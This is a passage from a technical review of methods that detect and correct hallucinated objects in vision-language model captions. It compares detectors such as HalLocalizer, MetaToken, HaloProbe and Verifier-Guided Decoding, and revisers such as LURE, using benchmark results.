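Park and colleagues trained a small model called HalLocalizer on HalLoc. It uses VisualBERT, an encoder that processes the image and the text together, followed by four simple classifiers, one for each type of hallucination. For every token, each classifier returns the probability of its type. A system could delete words that are very likely to be hallucinated and send doubtful ones to a slower checker.

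On HalLoc's test captions, HalLocalizer found 70% of the words for hallucinated objects, and 66% of the words it marked as hallucinated objects were marked correctly, for an F1 of 0.68. Its F1 was 0.64 for attributes, 0.71 for relations and 0.76 for scenes. Only about 5% of the words in these captions are wrong, and marking every word as a hallucinated object would give an F1 of 0.02. For errors of any type, HalLocalizer had an F1 of 0.71, compared with 0.17 when LLaVA's word probabilities were used to find them.

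Some versions of HalLocalizer also take a VLM's internal representation of the caption as input. This made the results on captions worse, with F1 for objects falling from 0.68 to 0.58 with InternVL and to 0.43 with LLaVA. Park and colleagues suggest that a VLM's internal signals become less reliable in longer texts, but leave the question open. Another possible reason is that people wrote the captions and GPT-4 added the errors, so the VLMs' internal signals would not contain traces of how the errors arose.

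HalLocalizer may also rely too much on the text. Park and colleagues added noise to the parts of the images that showed real objects, expecting the model to become less sure of those objects. The average hallucination probability rose only from 19.7% to 20.8% at the strongest noise setting. They interpret this as a gradual response to worse images. It could also mean that HalLocalizer recognises inserted errors partly by GPT-4's wording, which would not help with captions that a VLM wrote by itself. Alternatively, the noise may have been too weak to hide the objects, so a test without the images would be more informative.

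### A generated list of wrong words

Basak and colleagues fine-tune small VLMs to take an image and a caption and write either "None" or a comma-separated list of the wrong words. For the invented caption, the correct output would be "fork, handbag". The model assigns a probability to each word it writes, so this format also provides a measure of confidence.

The training set had 4,884 captions from LID, and the test set had 1,232. Objects in aerial photographs are often tiny and seen from unusual angles, which makes them hard for general-purpose VLMs. In the table, precision is the share of the model's answers that match the human labels, and recall is the share of the human labels that the model found.

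| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Seconds per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "None" | 49.11 | 38.27 | 43.01 | – |
| InternVL3-8B without fine-tuning | 55.61 | 45.16 | 49.84 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.63 | 71.92 | 51.10 | 4.25 |
| HalLocalizer, retrained on LID | 57.85 | 46.75 | 51.71 | 0.10 |
| InternVL3-8B, fine-tuned to classify | 68.03 | 71.37 | 69.66 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning | 64.78 | 76.22 | 70.04 | 5.19 |
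| InternVL3-1B, fine-tuned to write a list | 81.11 | 73.06 | 76.87 | 0.06 |
| InternVL3-8B, fine-tuned to write a list | 82.21 | 76.60 | 79.31 | 0.30 |

The program that always answers "None" scores 43.01 because 605 of the 1,232 test captions have no errors, and "None" counts as a correct answer for those. These captions also raise the other scores. On the 627 captions that contain errors, the fine-tuned InternVL3-8B has an F1 of 72.00 and a recall of 67.83. It therefore misses about a third of the hallucinated words, and a reviser that relied on its list would leave them in the caption. It also wrongly reports errors in 9.3% of the correct captions, or about 56.

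GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning finds 76.22% of the errors, almost as many as InternVL3-8B (76.60%). Its F1 is lower because it lists more words that the annotators did not mark. Some of these will be real objects that it wrongly rejects. But the scoring requires an exact match with the annotators' words, apart from capital letters and grammatical endings, so "white truck" would count as wrong if the label is "truck". Fine-tuned models learn the annotators' habits from the training captions, and GPT-5.4-mini had no such examples. The nine-point gap in F1 therefore probably overstates how much better InternVL3-8B is at recognising what is in the photograph.

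Even after retraining, HalLocalizer had an F1 of only 17.74 on the captions with errors, which may be partly due to the threshold. Park and colleagues chose the best threshold for each classifier on separate validation data, while Basak and colleagues marked a token only if "hallucinated" scored higher than "not hallucinated". Since wrong words are rare, a model can learn to give them low hallucination scores and still rank them above the correct ones. A lower threshold would then find more of them.

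#### Why writing a list works better

VisualBERT is much older and smaller than InternVL3, so HalLocalizer's low score doesn't show that classifying tokens is a bad method. Basak and colleagues made a fairer comparison by putting a classifier in place of the part of InternVL3 that writes text. F1 fell from 79.31 to 69.66 with the 8B model, and also fell by between 7 and 10 points with the smaller models.

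Most of the difference is in precision. The 1B and 2B models found slightly more errors as classifiers than when writing a list, but they also wrongly marked many more correct words as errors. Basak and colleagues argue that writing the answer makes better use of what the model learned in its original training. It also lets the model treat the caption as a whole, whereas a classifier judges each token separately and can go wrong on any of them.

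Listing errors works less well when a caption contains several of them. InternVL3-8B found the error in 84% of the captions with only one, but it found every error in only 40% of the 269 captions with more than one. If it had an independent 84% chance of finding each error, it would find all the errors in 71% of captions with two and 59% of captions with three. The actual 40% is much lower, so either captions with several errors are harder in other ways or the model tends to end its list too early. This matters because the long captions that VLMs write often contain more than one hallucination.

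The confidence scores help identify doubtful detections. Basak and colleagues ranked a sample of detections by confidence and asked people to judge the resulting corrections. People considered 92% of the corrections to be improvements in the quarter with the highest confidence, but only 52% in the quarter with the lowest. A system could apply the high-confidence corrections automatically and leave the rest for a person or another checker.

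### Reading the generator's internal signals

A generator produces evidence besides the text of its caption. It assigns a probability to each word, and its attention heads, which draw information from other parts of the input, assign weights to every part of the image and to the words so far. If it wrote "fork" mainly because of the words "a spoon and", these probabilities and weights might differ from those for an object it identified from the image.

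*MetaToken* (2024) uses this evidence to classify each object as real or hallucinated. Its classifier uses the object's position in the caption, the number of times the caption mentions it, the attention each of 32 heads gives to the image, and eight measures based on the word probabilities. The classifier is simple enough to train on 4,000 captions in less than a minute.

The classifier separated real objects from hallucinated ones with a ROC-AUC of 91.0% for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO photographs, compared with 70.7% when using only the word's probability. The most useful features were how many times the caption mentioned the object and the attention on the image. Four features were usually enough for good results.

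*MetaToken* also tested its classifier inside LURE, in place of LURE's rules, which flag doubtful objects by thresholds on word probability and position. On captions by InstructBLIP, LURE's rules flagged 76.5% of the hallucinated objects and 42.2% of the real ones. The classifier could flag 80% of the hallucinated objects and only 15.9% of the real ones. Even so, only 37% of the objects it flagged were hallucinated, because about nine in ten objects in InstructBLIP's captions are real.

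The best threshold depended on the generator. With InstructBLIP, flagging fewer objects gave the lowest CHAIRi, because LURE's reviser hallucinates more than InstructBLIP does and introduced new errors when it replaced real objects. With mPLUG-Owl, which hallucinated 30% of its objects, flagging every object gave the lowest CHAIRi. The CHAIR scores don't measure how many real objects this removed.

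#### Why attention can mislead

*HaloProbe* (2026) shows that a generator's attention to the image is lower on average for hallucinated objects than for real ones, but mostly not when the objects are at the same position in a caption. Attention to the image falls as the caption gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to come later. The invented numbers in the table show how this difference in position can reverse the comparison.

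| | Attention early in the caption | Attention late in the caption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects (80% early) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated objects (20% early) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Hallucinated objects get more attention at both positions, but real objects have the higher average because most of them come early. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Repetition also skews the averages, since first mentions get more attention and real objects are more likely to be mentioned more than once.

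HaloProbe therefore separates the features of the caption from the generator's internal signals. It trains one small network on data in which real and hallucinated objects are equally common at each position and number of mentions. The network cannot succeed by learning that late objects are usually wrong, so it has to use attention and word probabilities. A second network learns only how often objects with a given position and number of mentions are real. If $f$ is the first network's probability that the object is real and $g$ is the second's, HaloProbe combines them with Bayes' rule:

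$$p(\text{real}) = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose $f$ is 0.2 for both the man and the fork in the invented caption, so the internal signals suggest that both are hallucinated. The man comes first, where nearly all objects are real, so $g$ might be 0.97 and the result is 0.89. The fork comes later and is mentioned only once, so if $g$ is 0.70, the result is 0.37 and HaloProbe rejects it. Treating the two objects differently despite the same internal evidence is right on average, but it makes an early hallucination hard to catch.

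#### How well HaloProbe works

HaloProbe's ROC-AUC for LLaVA-1.5 is 93.5%, and its accuracy is 90.0%. About 84% of the objects are real, so accepting every object would already give about 84% accuracy. The published precision and recall imply that HaloProbe accepts about 96% of real objects and about 40% of hallucinated ones. Out of 1,000 mentions, it would reject roughly 35 real objects and 100 hallucinated ones, and leave about 65 hallucinated ones in place.

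With GPT-5 as the reviser, this reduced CHAIRi for LLaVA-1.5 from 15.2% to 5.2% and CHAIRs from 51.6% to 17.6%. *HaloProbe* also reports an F1 score that combines the accuracy of the mentioned objects with coverage, and this hardly changed (75.1 to 75.2). Since accuracy rose by about ten points, coverage must have fallen (by a rough calculation, from 67% to 62%), which means the revision removed some real objects along with the hallucinated ones.

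HaloProbe also halved CHAIRs for the newer Qwen3-VL, from 24.8% to 12.2%. That result is harder to interpret because CHAIR, which supplied both the training labels and the final score, makes many mistakes on Qwen3-VL's captions.

A classifier that uses only an object's position and repetition in the caption, with no information about the image, reaches a ROC-AUC of 81.7%. A hallucination detector can therefore score well while relying mostly on where objects occur in a caption. *HaloProbe* tested this weakness on hallucinated objects from early in captions and real objects from late in them, the reverse of the usual pattern. An ordinary classifier was right 52.7% of the time, about as often as guessing, while HaloProbe was right 62.3% of the time. Separating position and repetition from the other evidence therefore helps, but HaloProbe still makes many mistakes on these objects.

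### Checking objects while the caption is being written

Verifier-Guided Decoding, introduced in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026), uses similar signals before the caption is finished. When the generator finishes naming an object, a small classifier estimates the risk that the object is absent. If the risk is too high, the system goes back to the start of the name, blocks that word and its synonyms, and lets the generator continue.

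Rejecting a hallucinated object as soon as it appears can prevent errors that are awkward to repair later. If the system rejects "handbag" immediately, the generator might continue with "a chair stands nearby", and the chair won't have to be separated from a clause about the handbag later. But the replacement can also be wrong. If the system mistakenly rejects "spoon", it blocks the correct word and might push the generator towards "fork". The same classifier that failed on "spoon" would then check "fork".

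The classifier calculates the risk as

$$r = \sigma(w \cdot \phi + b)$$

where $\phi$ is a list of measurements, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in OWL-ViT's score. For LLaVA-1.5 there are 2,051 measurements. Three describe the generator's confidence, and the rest describe two things for each of its 1,024 attention heads, the attention on the image and the attention on the first token of the input. The first token acts as a "sink" that collects attention with nowhere more useful to go.

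Attention to the sink changes differently in different heads. When the researchers masked an object in an image, a head that links words to the image shifted some of its attention to the sink. Another head, which helps continue the sentence, shifted attention from the sink to the recent words. Hallucinated objects raise attention to the sink in 455 heads and lower it in 569. Averaging over all heads cancels these effects and gives a ROC-AUC of 50.4%, no better than guessing, while the full classifier reaches 93.5%.

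Part of this performance again comes from familiar patterns, since the object's category and position alone give 79.4%, close to HaloProbe's result with position and repetition. Among objects of the same category at similar positions, the classifier's ROC-AUC falls to 88.2%. The internal signals therefore contain information about the image, but less than the overall result suggests.

Users can choose how strict the system is by changing the classifier's threshold. The researchers set the threshold on separate COCO images so that the classifier would accept either 90% or 70% of real objects. The table shows the results, with coverage measured on AMBER, a different benchmark.

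| Generator and setting | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no checking | 50.0% | 15.4% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 90% setting | 34.8% | 9.7% | 50.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 70% setting | 13.4% | 4.6% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, no checking | 27.4% | 8.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 90% setting | 15.8% | 4.7% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 70% setting | 10.0% | 3.2% | 40.4% |

At the 90% setting, LLaVA-1.5 loses almost no coverage, probably because the new text mentions other real objects in place of those the classifier wrongly rejects. Qwen2-VL loses about 13 points at the same setting. A system that corrects finished captions could make up for wrongly removed objects in this way only if its reviser had access to the image and could add objects.

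Checking during generation also adds fairly little overhead. A caption took 2.73 seconds instead of 1.69, and the method needs no separate reviser. But it cannot correct a caption that already exists.

### What each system needs

A system can check only generators that provide the evidence it needs. A company that buys captions through an online service usually receives only the text, so it cannot use a system that depends on the generator's attention weights.

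| System | What it reads | Works if only the image and caption are available |
|---|---|---|
| M-HalDetect's classifier | Image and text | Yes |
| HalLocalizer, basic version | Image and text | Yes |
| Basak and colleagues' models | Image and text | Yes |
| MetaToken and HaloProbe | Caption, word probabilities and attention | No |
| Verifier-Guided Decoding | Word probabilities and attention, with control over generation | No |

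If the generator is open, its user can recalculate the internal signals later by running the image and finished caption through the model again, so they don't have to be saved when the caption is written.

### New generators, images and objects

A hallucination detector is most useful if it also works on captions unlike those it learned from. The clearest test would be to train it on one generator's captions and test it on another's. *MetaToken*, *HaloProbe* and *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* all report results for several generators, but they train a new classifier for each one. This is hard to avoid, because the classifiers learn the behaviour of particular attention heads, and the same head in another model may behave differently. The six classifiers for Verifier-Guided Decoding had ROC-AUCs between 92.7% and 93.9%, which shows that the training method works on different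 generators. It does not show that a classifier trained on one generator works on another.

Models that read only the image and the caption could in principle check captions from any generator. Basak and colleagues call their model independent of the generator for this reason, but this refers only to its inputs. They don't compare its accuracy on generators it was trained on with its accuracy on new ones. It could be less accurate on a new generator whose captions are, for example, longer and contain more errors. HalLocalizer faces a larger change between training and use, from errors that GPT-4 inserted to errors that VLMs make themselves, and Park and colleagues tested it only on inserted errors.

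The evidence on new kinds of images also comes mostly from retraining. MetaToken's ROC-AUC for LLaVA-1.5 was 89.6% on street scenes, nearly as high as on COCO, but only after training on them. Basak and colleagues retrained their models on HalLoc's captions of ordinary photographs. InternVL3-8B reached an F1 of 86.24 and HalLocalizer 74.14, a much smaller gap than on aerial photographs. The 1B model scored 74.71, almost the same as HalLocalizer, so the advantage of a newer VLM that writes a list seems to depend on model size and image difficulty.

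Verifier-Guided Decoding directly tests transfer to new images. It trains its classifier for LLaVA-1.5 on 4,031 object mentions from COCO images, then applies it unchanged to NoCaps, a benchmark of 4,500 images designed to test captions of novel objects. The evaluation counts captions that mention an object confirmed absent from the image by labels from Open Images, another photo collection. At the 90% setting, the share of such captions fell from 8.90% to 7.89%, a statistically significant difference, while the captions stayed about as long as before.

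That is a reduction of 11%, compared with 30% for CHAIRs on COCO. The classifier seems to help less on unfamiliar images, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the NoCaps captions have only about 12 words and the labels are different. The stricter 70% setting lowered the share to 5.04%, but coverage fell from 20.0% to 15.5%. The main results combine all the images, so they don't show whether the classifier works as well for objects outside COCO's 80 categories as for the ones it was trained on.

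## Rewriting the caption

A list such as "fork, handbag" identifies the errors in the invented caption of the man at the table but does not specify the new wording. A reviser can delete the two objects, replace them with something that is in the image, or rephrase the sentence around them. LURE, the reviser that Zhou and colleagues trained end to end, works without such a list.

### Signs that an object is doubtful

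Zhou and colleagues based LURE on three patterns in the hallucinations of VLMs: co-occurrence, uncertainty and position.

Co-occurrence means that some objects often appear together in descriptions, so a generator may mention a fork just because there is a spoon. If $\mathcal{S}(o)$ is the set of descriptions that mention object $o$, the co-occurrence score of a description is

$$\mathrm{CoScore} = \sum_{h} \sum_{o \neq h} \frac{|\mathcal{S}(h) \cap \mathcal{S}(o)|}{|\mathcal{S}(h)| + |\mathcal{S}(o)|}$$

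where $h$ runs over the hallucinated objects in the description and $o$ over all its other objects. If 100 descriptions mention a fork, 80 mention a spoon and 60 mention both, this pair adds 60/180, or 0.33. Descriptions with hallucinations tended to have higher scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula, taken literally, gives zero to every description without a hallucination.

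Uncertainty comes from the probability that the generator assigned to the object's name, given the image $x$ and the preceding words $s_{<i}$:

$$\mathrm{UnScore} = -\log p(o \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

A word with a probability of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.1. In one description by MiniGPT-4, the hallucinated word "window" had a probability of 0.15, and so an uncertainty of 1.9. The word "book" was slightly more likely, at 0.17, so no word was clearly the most likely.

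Position is the place of the object's name in the description, divided by the description's length $N$:

$$\mathrm{PoScore} = \frac{\mathrm{Index}(o)}{N}$$

In the invented caption, "man" is the second of 25 words and has a position score of 0.08, while "handbag" is the 21st and scores 0.84. Hallucinations were most common near the end of descriptions, even short ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a generator describes the image closely at first and then builds on its own earlier mistakes.

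### Training on corrupted captions

LURE's reviser learns to turn a corrupted caption back into the original. The training set starts with 5,000 images and their correct descriptions, which GPT-3.5 corrupts in two steps. It first lists three other objects likely to be in the scene, based on the description alone. It then inserts one of these into the description, along with one object that MiniGPT-4 named with low confidence when it described the same image.

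GPT-3.5 did not always keep to one object from each list. It added fries, a napkin, a water glass, and salt and pepper shakers to a description of a woman eating at a table. Any of these could actually be on the table, and the training procedure does not check them against the image. If the napkin is there, this example teaches the reviser to delete a real object.

A program then replaces doubtful objects with the placeholder "[IDK]". An object counts as doubtful if its uncertainty is above one threshold or its position in the caption is above another. The reviser, a fine-tuned copy of MiniGPT-4, receives the image and the masked caption and learns to write the original description. Training takes about ten minutes on one GPU.

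LURE masks captions in the same way when it corrects them. Suppose the thresholds catch every object with a probability below 0.3 and every object in the last fifth of the caption. If the generator gave "napkin" a probability of 0.25 and "fork" 0.20, the reviser would receive this version of the invented caption:

> A man sits at a table with a sandwich on a [IDK], a cup, a spoon and a [IDK]; a [IDK] hangs on a [IDK].

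A good reviser would use the image to restore the napkin and the chair and to drop the other two objects. The mask hides the generator's original word, but "a spoon and a" still makes "fork" a likely next word, so the reviser can repeat the mistake if it relies too much on the text.

Masking by uncertainty requires the generator's token probabilities, while masking by position requires only the text.

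### What LURE gains

Zhou and colleagues tested LURE on six generators' descriptions of 5,000 COCO images. The last two columns show how much the numbers of hallucinated and correct objects fell.

| Generator | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Fewer hallucinated objects | Fewer correct objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.8% → 19.7% | 7.3% → 4.9% | 41% | 0.7% |
| LLaVA | 54.0% → 27.1% | 11.3% → 6.4% | 57% | 2.2% |
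| MMGPT | 56.6% → 22.2% | 11.0% → 5.6% | 69% | 1.4% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 58.8% → 35.3% | 13.7% → 9.1% | 52% | 1.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 71.2% → 18.8% | 16.5% → 5.4% | 62% | 1.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 40.0% → 21.0% | 8.2% → 5.1% | 55% | 2.7% |

The loss of correct objects is small, but it is a net figure, so if the reviser deletes a real spoon and adds a real plate, the number stays the same. Masking puts many real objects at risk, including 42.2% of those in InstructBLIP's captions in *MetaToken*'s test. The number of correct objects fell by only 2.7% here, so the reviser probably restored most of the masked ones or mentioned others in their place.

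mPLUG-Owl had the highest CHAIRs before revision and the lowest afterwards. As with Woodpecker, the result seems to depend at least as much on the models that do the correcting as on the generator. MiniGPT-4 gained the least. LURE's reviser is a fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, so the two models may miss the same things, but MiniGPT-4's captions also had the fewest errors to correct.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether extra training data alone explains the improvement, and which parts of LURE matter. The table shows the results for MiniGPT-4's captions.

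| Version | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 26.8% | 7.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 fine-tuned on the reviser's data | 31.0% | 7.2% |
| LURE without co-occurrence | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| LURE without uncertainty | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| LURE without position | 22.3% | 5.8% |
| LURE with a reviser built on LLaMA-Adapter | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| LURE with a reviser built on mPLUG-Owl | 22.1% | 5.4% |
| Full LURE | 19.7% | 4.9% |

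Fine-tuning the generator on the same data made CHAIRs worse and hardly changed CHAIRi. This could be because the model learned to write longer descriptions, which have more chances to include an error. The data therefore seems useful for teaching a model to revise captions but not to write them.

Leaving out any of LURE's three factors raises CHAIRs by 1.5 to 2.9 points. Uncertainty matters least, and it is the only factor that needs token probabilities. The version without uncertainty keeps 5.6 of the 7.1 points of improvement and should work with any generator, although Patil and colleagues write that LURE can't be used with closed-source VLMs.

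#### A reviser that hallucinates

The reviser is itself a VLM, so it can also add hallucinations, but this is less of a problem than the models' own hallucination rates suggest. mPLUG-Owl hallucinates in 71.2% of its own captions, yet a reviser built on it lowered MiniGPT-4's CHAIRs from 26.8% to 22.1%. Revising is probably easier than describing an image from scratch, because most of the caption is already right.

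The risk grows when the generator is better than the reviser, as *MetaToken* found with InstructBLIP. Ren and colleagues cite results on MME's existence questions that suggest the same thing. LURE raised MiniGPT-4's score from 135 to 155 but lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's from 190 to 180. The drop amounts to only two of the 60 questions, so it is weak evidence by itself.

LURE also works on photographs from outside COCO. On 200 ImageNet images, it cut the share of LLaVA's captions that people judged to contain a hallucination from 58.0% to 24.0%. For MiniGPT-4, the share fell from 31.5% to 22.5%.

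A corrected caption can also help a VLM answer questions. When LLaVA received its own description, corrected by LURE, along with each question, its accuracy on adversarial POPE questions about A-OKVQA images rose from 50.1% to 69.9%. With the uncorrected description, accuracy was 65.1%, so about three-quarters of the improvement came from having a description at all. The correction mattered more on GQA images, where accuracy rose from 49.8% to 67.6% with the uncorrected description and to 78.7% with the corrected one.

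### Revision from self-feedback

VOLCANO, from 2023, is also trained to revise, but it first writes a critique of its own answer and then uses it to rewrite the answer. A person can read the critique, whereas LURE's masks show only which objects were in doubt.

Patil and colleagues object that a model is likely to have the same difficulty interpreting the image when it checks its own answer. LogicCheckGPT's results suggest that this is true of some errors but not all.

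### Delete, generalise or replace

Systems that check the caption separately can use a much simpler reviser. Ren and colleagues' SSAV uses fixed rules that delete the phrase naming a rejected object, or neutralise it if deletion would break the sentence. The rules leave all other text unchanged, so they cannot add a new object, and they can delete an object the checker accepted only if it is in the same phrase as a rejected one.

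The table shows some possible results for the second half of the invented caption, "a handbag hangs on a chair".

| Edit | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the object | "hangs on a chair" | Not a sentence |
| Delete the clause | nothing | Loses the real chair |
| Use a vague word | "something hangs on a chair" | Still false if nothing hangs there |
| Rephrase | "there is a chair" | Requires a language model |
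| Replace the object | "a scarf hangs on a chair" | Requires the image, and may be wrong |

CHAIR would count no hallucinations in any of these, as long as the scarf doesn't count as one of its 80 categories. It therefore gives full credit for "something hangs on a chair", even though that caption would still give a reader a false idea of the scene.

The best edit depends on why the generator was wrong. If it mistook a scarf for a handbag, replacing the word preserves the true observation that something hangs on the chair. If it added the handbag only because similar scenes often include one, there is nothing to replace it with, and the reviser should delete it. A list of wrong words isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but the checker's evidence sometimes is. For example, if a search for "fork" returns a box around a spoon, that suggests the generator misidentified the spoon, while an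 empty result suggests it invented the fork.

A language model can rephrase the sentence, but it has more freedom to introduce errors, especially with a prompt like Woodpecker's, which also allows it to enrich the caption. Zhou and colleagues tested two simple rewriting methods as baselines for LURE, and both show how much the result depends on the evidence used. In one, GPT-3.5 rewrote each description to agree with a short caption by BLIP-2. This lowered CHAIRs for mPLUG-Owl from 71.2% to 22.0%, close to LURE's 18.8%, but only lowered MiniGPT-4's from 26.8% to 25.3%. In the other, GPT-3.5 removed whatever didn't fit what descriptions by five other VLMs had in common. This raised CHAIRs for MiniGPT-4 from 26.8% to 41.0%, and for InstructBLIP from 40.0% to 51.0%. The other models' descriptions contained more hallucinations than those by MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, and GPT-3.5 had no way to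 identify them.

#### Limiting the size of an edit

One way to control a language model is to limit the size of its edits. Patil and colleagues set limits of 3 and 50 characters in RelCheck, measured by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the old text into the new one.

Fifty characters are enough for a fairly substantial correction. In one example, LLaVA generated the phrase "multiple people walking down the street". The scene graph and the VQA answers indicated that the people were sitting, so RelCheck changed the phrase to "multiple people sitting at a café's sidewalk". This corrected both the action and the place in fewer than 30 character changes.

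RelCheck would also accept a good correction of the invented caption. Changing the second half to "there is a chair" and removing the fork takes a little under 30 changes. But edit size doesn't show whether a correction is right, and RelCheck would also accept deleting the whole second half and the fork, which takes only about 40 changes but loses the real chair.

Both limits can also block good corrections. If the generator called a cart a car, the correction would add only one letter, and RelCheck would leave the error in the caption. The upper limit would probably reject many of LURE's revisions, which made MiniGPT-4's descriptions about ten words shorter on average.

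A separate limit for each error would suit long captions better than a single limit for the whole text. RelCheck's reviser already lists its edits separately and gives each a confidence of "high" or "medium", so a system could accept the edit for the fork and reject the one for the handbag.

### How much error comes from the list

A caption can still contain a hallucination after correction because the checker missed it or the reviser failed to remove it. Basak and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that can separate these causes. They gave the reviser, GPT-5.2, captions of aerial photographs from their test set, with either the true list of errors from human annotators or the list predicted by their best hallucination detector, InternVL3-8B. GPT-5.2 did not see the photographs. The last column converts CHAIRs into a number of captions, out of 1,232.

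| List of errors | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Captions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 47.89% | 7.04% | 590 |
| Predicted by InternVL3-8B | 19.07% | 2.67% | 235 |
| True errors | 5.76% | 0.79% | 71 |

With a perfect list, 71 captions still contain a hallucination. With the predicted list there are 235, so the extra 164 come from mistakes in detection. The share of the remaining error that comes from detection is therefore

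$$\frac{19.07 - 5.76}{19.07} \approx 70\%$$

InternVL3-8B's list achieves about 68% of the reduction in CHAIRs that the true list makes possible, and the share is the same for CHAIRi. This fits the model's recall of about 68% on captions with errors.

GPT-5.2 may not have caused all of the other 30% of the errors, because CHAIR and the human annotators may disagree about some objects. If the annotators had not marked an object, GPT-5.2 would leave it in the caption, even if CHAIR counted it as hallucinated.

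But this split applies only to a strong reviser. Basak and colleagues also gave the predicted list to smaller open models. Gemma-4-26B-A4B had a CHAIRs of 19.48%, almost the same as GPT-5.2, while Qwen3.5-4B did worse, at 28.65%. A weak reviser can therefore raise CHAIRs by about nine points. RelCheck could not show this difference because it compared only two strong revisers.

The calculation also excludes false removals, which CHAIR doesn't count. The text-only prompt instructs the reviser to remove the listed words, so if InternVL3-8B lists a truck that is in the image, the reviser will delete it from the caption.

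### Showing the image to the reviser

When Basak and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the image as well as a list of the true errors, the share of captions with a hallucination (CHAIRs) rose from 5.76% to 11.69%, or from 71 captions to 144. This is surprising because a reviser that sees the image should be able to do better than one that can only follow a list.

The most likely explanation is that the two prompts differ. The text-only prompt labels the listed words as hallucinations that the model must remove, while the prompt with the image labels them only as "suspected" and requires the model to verify each one before changing anything. If GPT-5.2 received this second prompt with the true list, it could keep a word that human annotators had marked as hallucinated whenever it judged the object to be present. General-purpose VLMs are often wrong about small objects in aerial photographs, so verifying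 a correct list can only introduce errors.

Part of the increase may also come from the new objects that the reviser writes in place of hallucinations. Some will be wrong, and others may be right but missing from the annotations, in which case CHAIR counts them as hallucinations. Deleting an object carries neither risk. The published scores don't separate these causes, and they don't show what would happen if GPT-5.2 had the image but had to accept the list.

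The benefits of giving models the image are easiest to see in individual captions. In one photograph, the generator had called an auto-rickshaw a car. Gemma and Qwen models with access to the image replaced "car" with "auto-rickshaw", while text-only versions deleted "car". In another, the generator had called a car a truck. Models with the image corrected this to "car" or "white car", but some without it wrote the vague "vehicle", and one left the broken phrase "a parked next to a tree". The prompt with the image forbids adding objects that are not in the original caption, so these replacements arguably broke the rules.

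Average scores show a smaller benefit. Removing nearly all the hallucinations without the image hardly changed CLIPScore, which measures how similar a caption's vector is to the image's (73.93 to 73.88). Giving GPT-5.2 the image raised it to 74.32, so CLIPScore seems to respond more to added content than to removed errors. ALOHa, where higher scores are better, fell from 43.50 to 41.64.

Verification should be more useful with the predicted list, because the reviser can keep real objects that the detector wrongly listed. Basak and colleagues tested this with open models.

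| Reviser, with the predicted list | CHAIRs without the image | CHAIRs with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 19.48% | 19.72% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 22.81% | 28.25% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.11% | 27.11% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.65% | 32.71% |

The two larger models did about as well with the image as without it, and the two smaller ones did worse with it. Giving Gemma-4-26B-A4B the image raised its ALOHa score from 43.18 to 43.78, perhaps because the model replaced objects correctly or kept real ones. Rewriting with the image took more than twice as long, though still only 0.62 seconds per caption.

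These results favour deleting every word on a reliable list of hallucinated objects when the reader needs to be sure that each object in the caption is there. But deletion can lose important information about what is in the photograph. If the caption calls an auto-rickshaw a car, deleting "car" leaves the auto-rickshaw out. A system could instead require the reviser to remove each listed word, let it propose a replacement from the image, and then check the replacement like any other mention.

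### Adding objects that the caption missed

Some systems also add objects that the generator never mentioned. *ProCap* (Das Adhikary, Hazra and Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that ReFrame does this for images by running an object detector after an existing captioning model. ReFrame compares the detected objects with the caption, adds missing ones and removes hallucinated ones.

Adding objects to a caption is riskier than checking the ones it already mentions, because most objects a system could search for are not in the image. Suppose a caption leaves out three real objects, and the system also searches for 70 kinds of object that are absent. On random POPE questions, RelCheck answers "yes" for about 80% of present objects and 4% of absent ones. At those rates, the system would add 2.4 real objects and 2.8 hallucinated ones on average. Adding objects therefore requires a much stricter threshold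 than deciding whether to keep a mention.

The reviser also needs different evidence to undo its own false removals. If Grounding DINO missed the spoon mentioned in the invented caption and the reviser deleted it, searching the image with Grounding DINO again would miss the spoon again.

#### Ranking objects by prominence

A caption that listed every detected object would be tedious to read, so ProCap ranks them first. It works on videos. A captioning model describes selected frames, and the object detector YOLOv8 finds the objects in them. Das Adhikary and colleagues then give each object a prominence score:

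$$\Pi = A\,(P + D - PD)$$

$A$ is the average share of the frame that the object's box covers, and $P$ is the share of frames in which the object appears. $D$ is meant to capture movement and interaction, but the published formula measures the object's average distance from the other objects, not how that distance changes.

In a video of a mother and her newborn baby, the baby's box covered 59% of the frame and the baby appeared in 40% of the frames, for a score of about 0.24. A dining table scored only 0.016.

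For a single photograph, the object appears in the only frame, so $P$ and the bracketed term are both 1, whatever the value of $D$. The score is just the size of the box. In the photograph of the man at the table, this would rank the table and the man near the top and the spoon near the bottom. Ranking by size works poorly for a blind person looking for a small bottle of medicine.

#### Adding objects in rounds

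ProCap first prompts a language model to combine the frame captions into one short caption. It then compares this caption with the prominent objects and prompts the language model to include the missing ones "if relevant". The process repeats until no prominent objects are missing or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

The initial caption of the mother and baby was "A newborn baby is seen inside a hospital room." The first round added the mother, and the second added the table:

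> A mother cradles her newborn baby while sitting at a table in the hospital.

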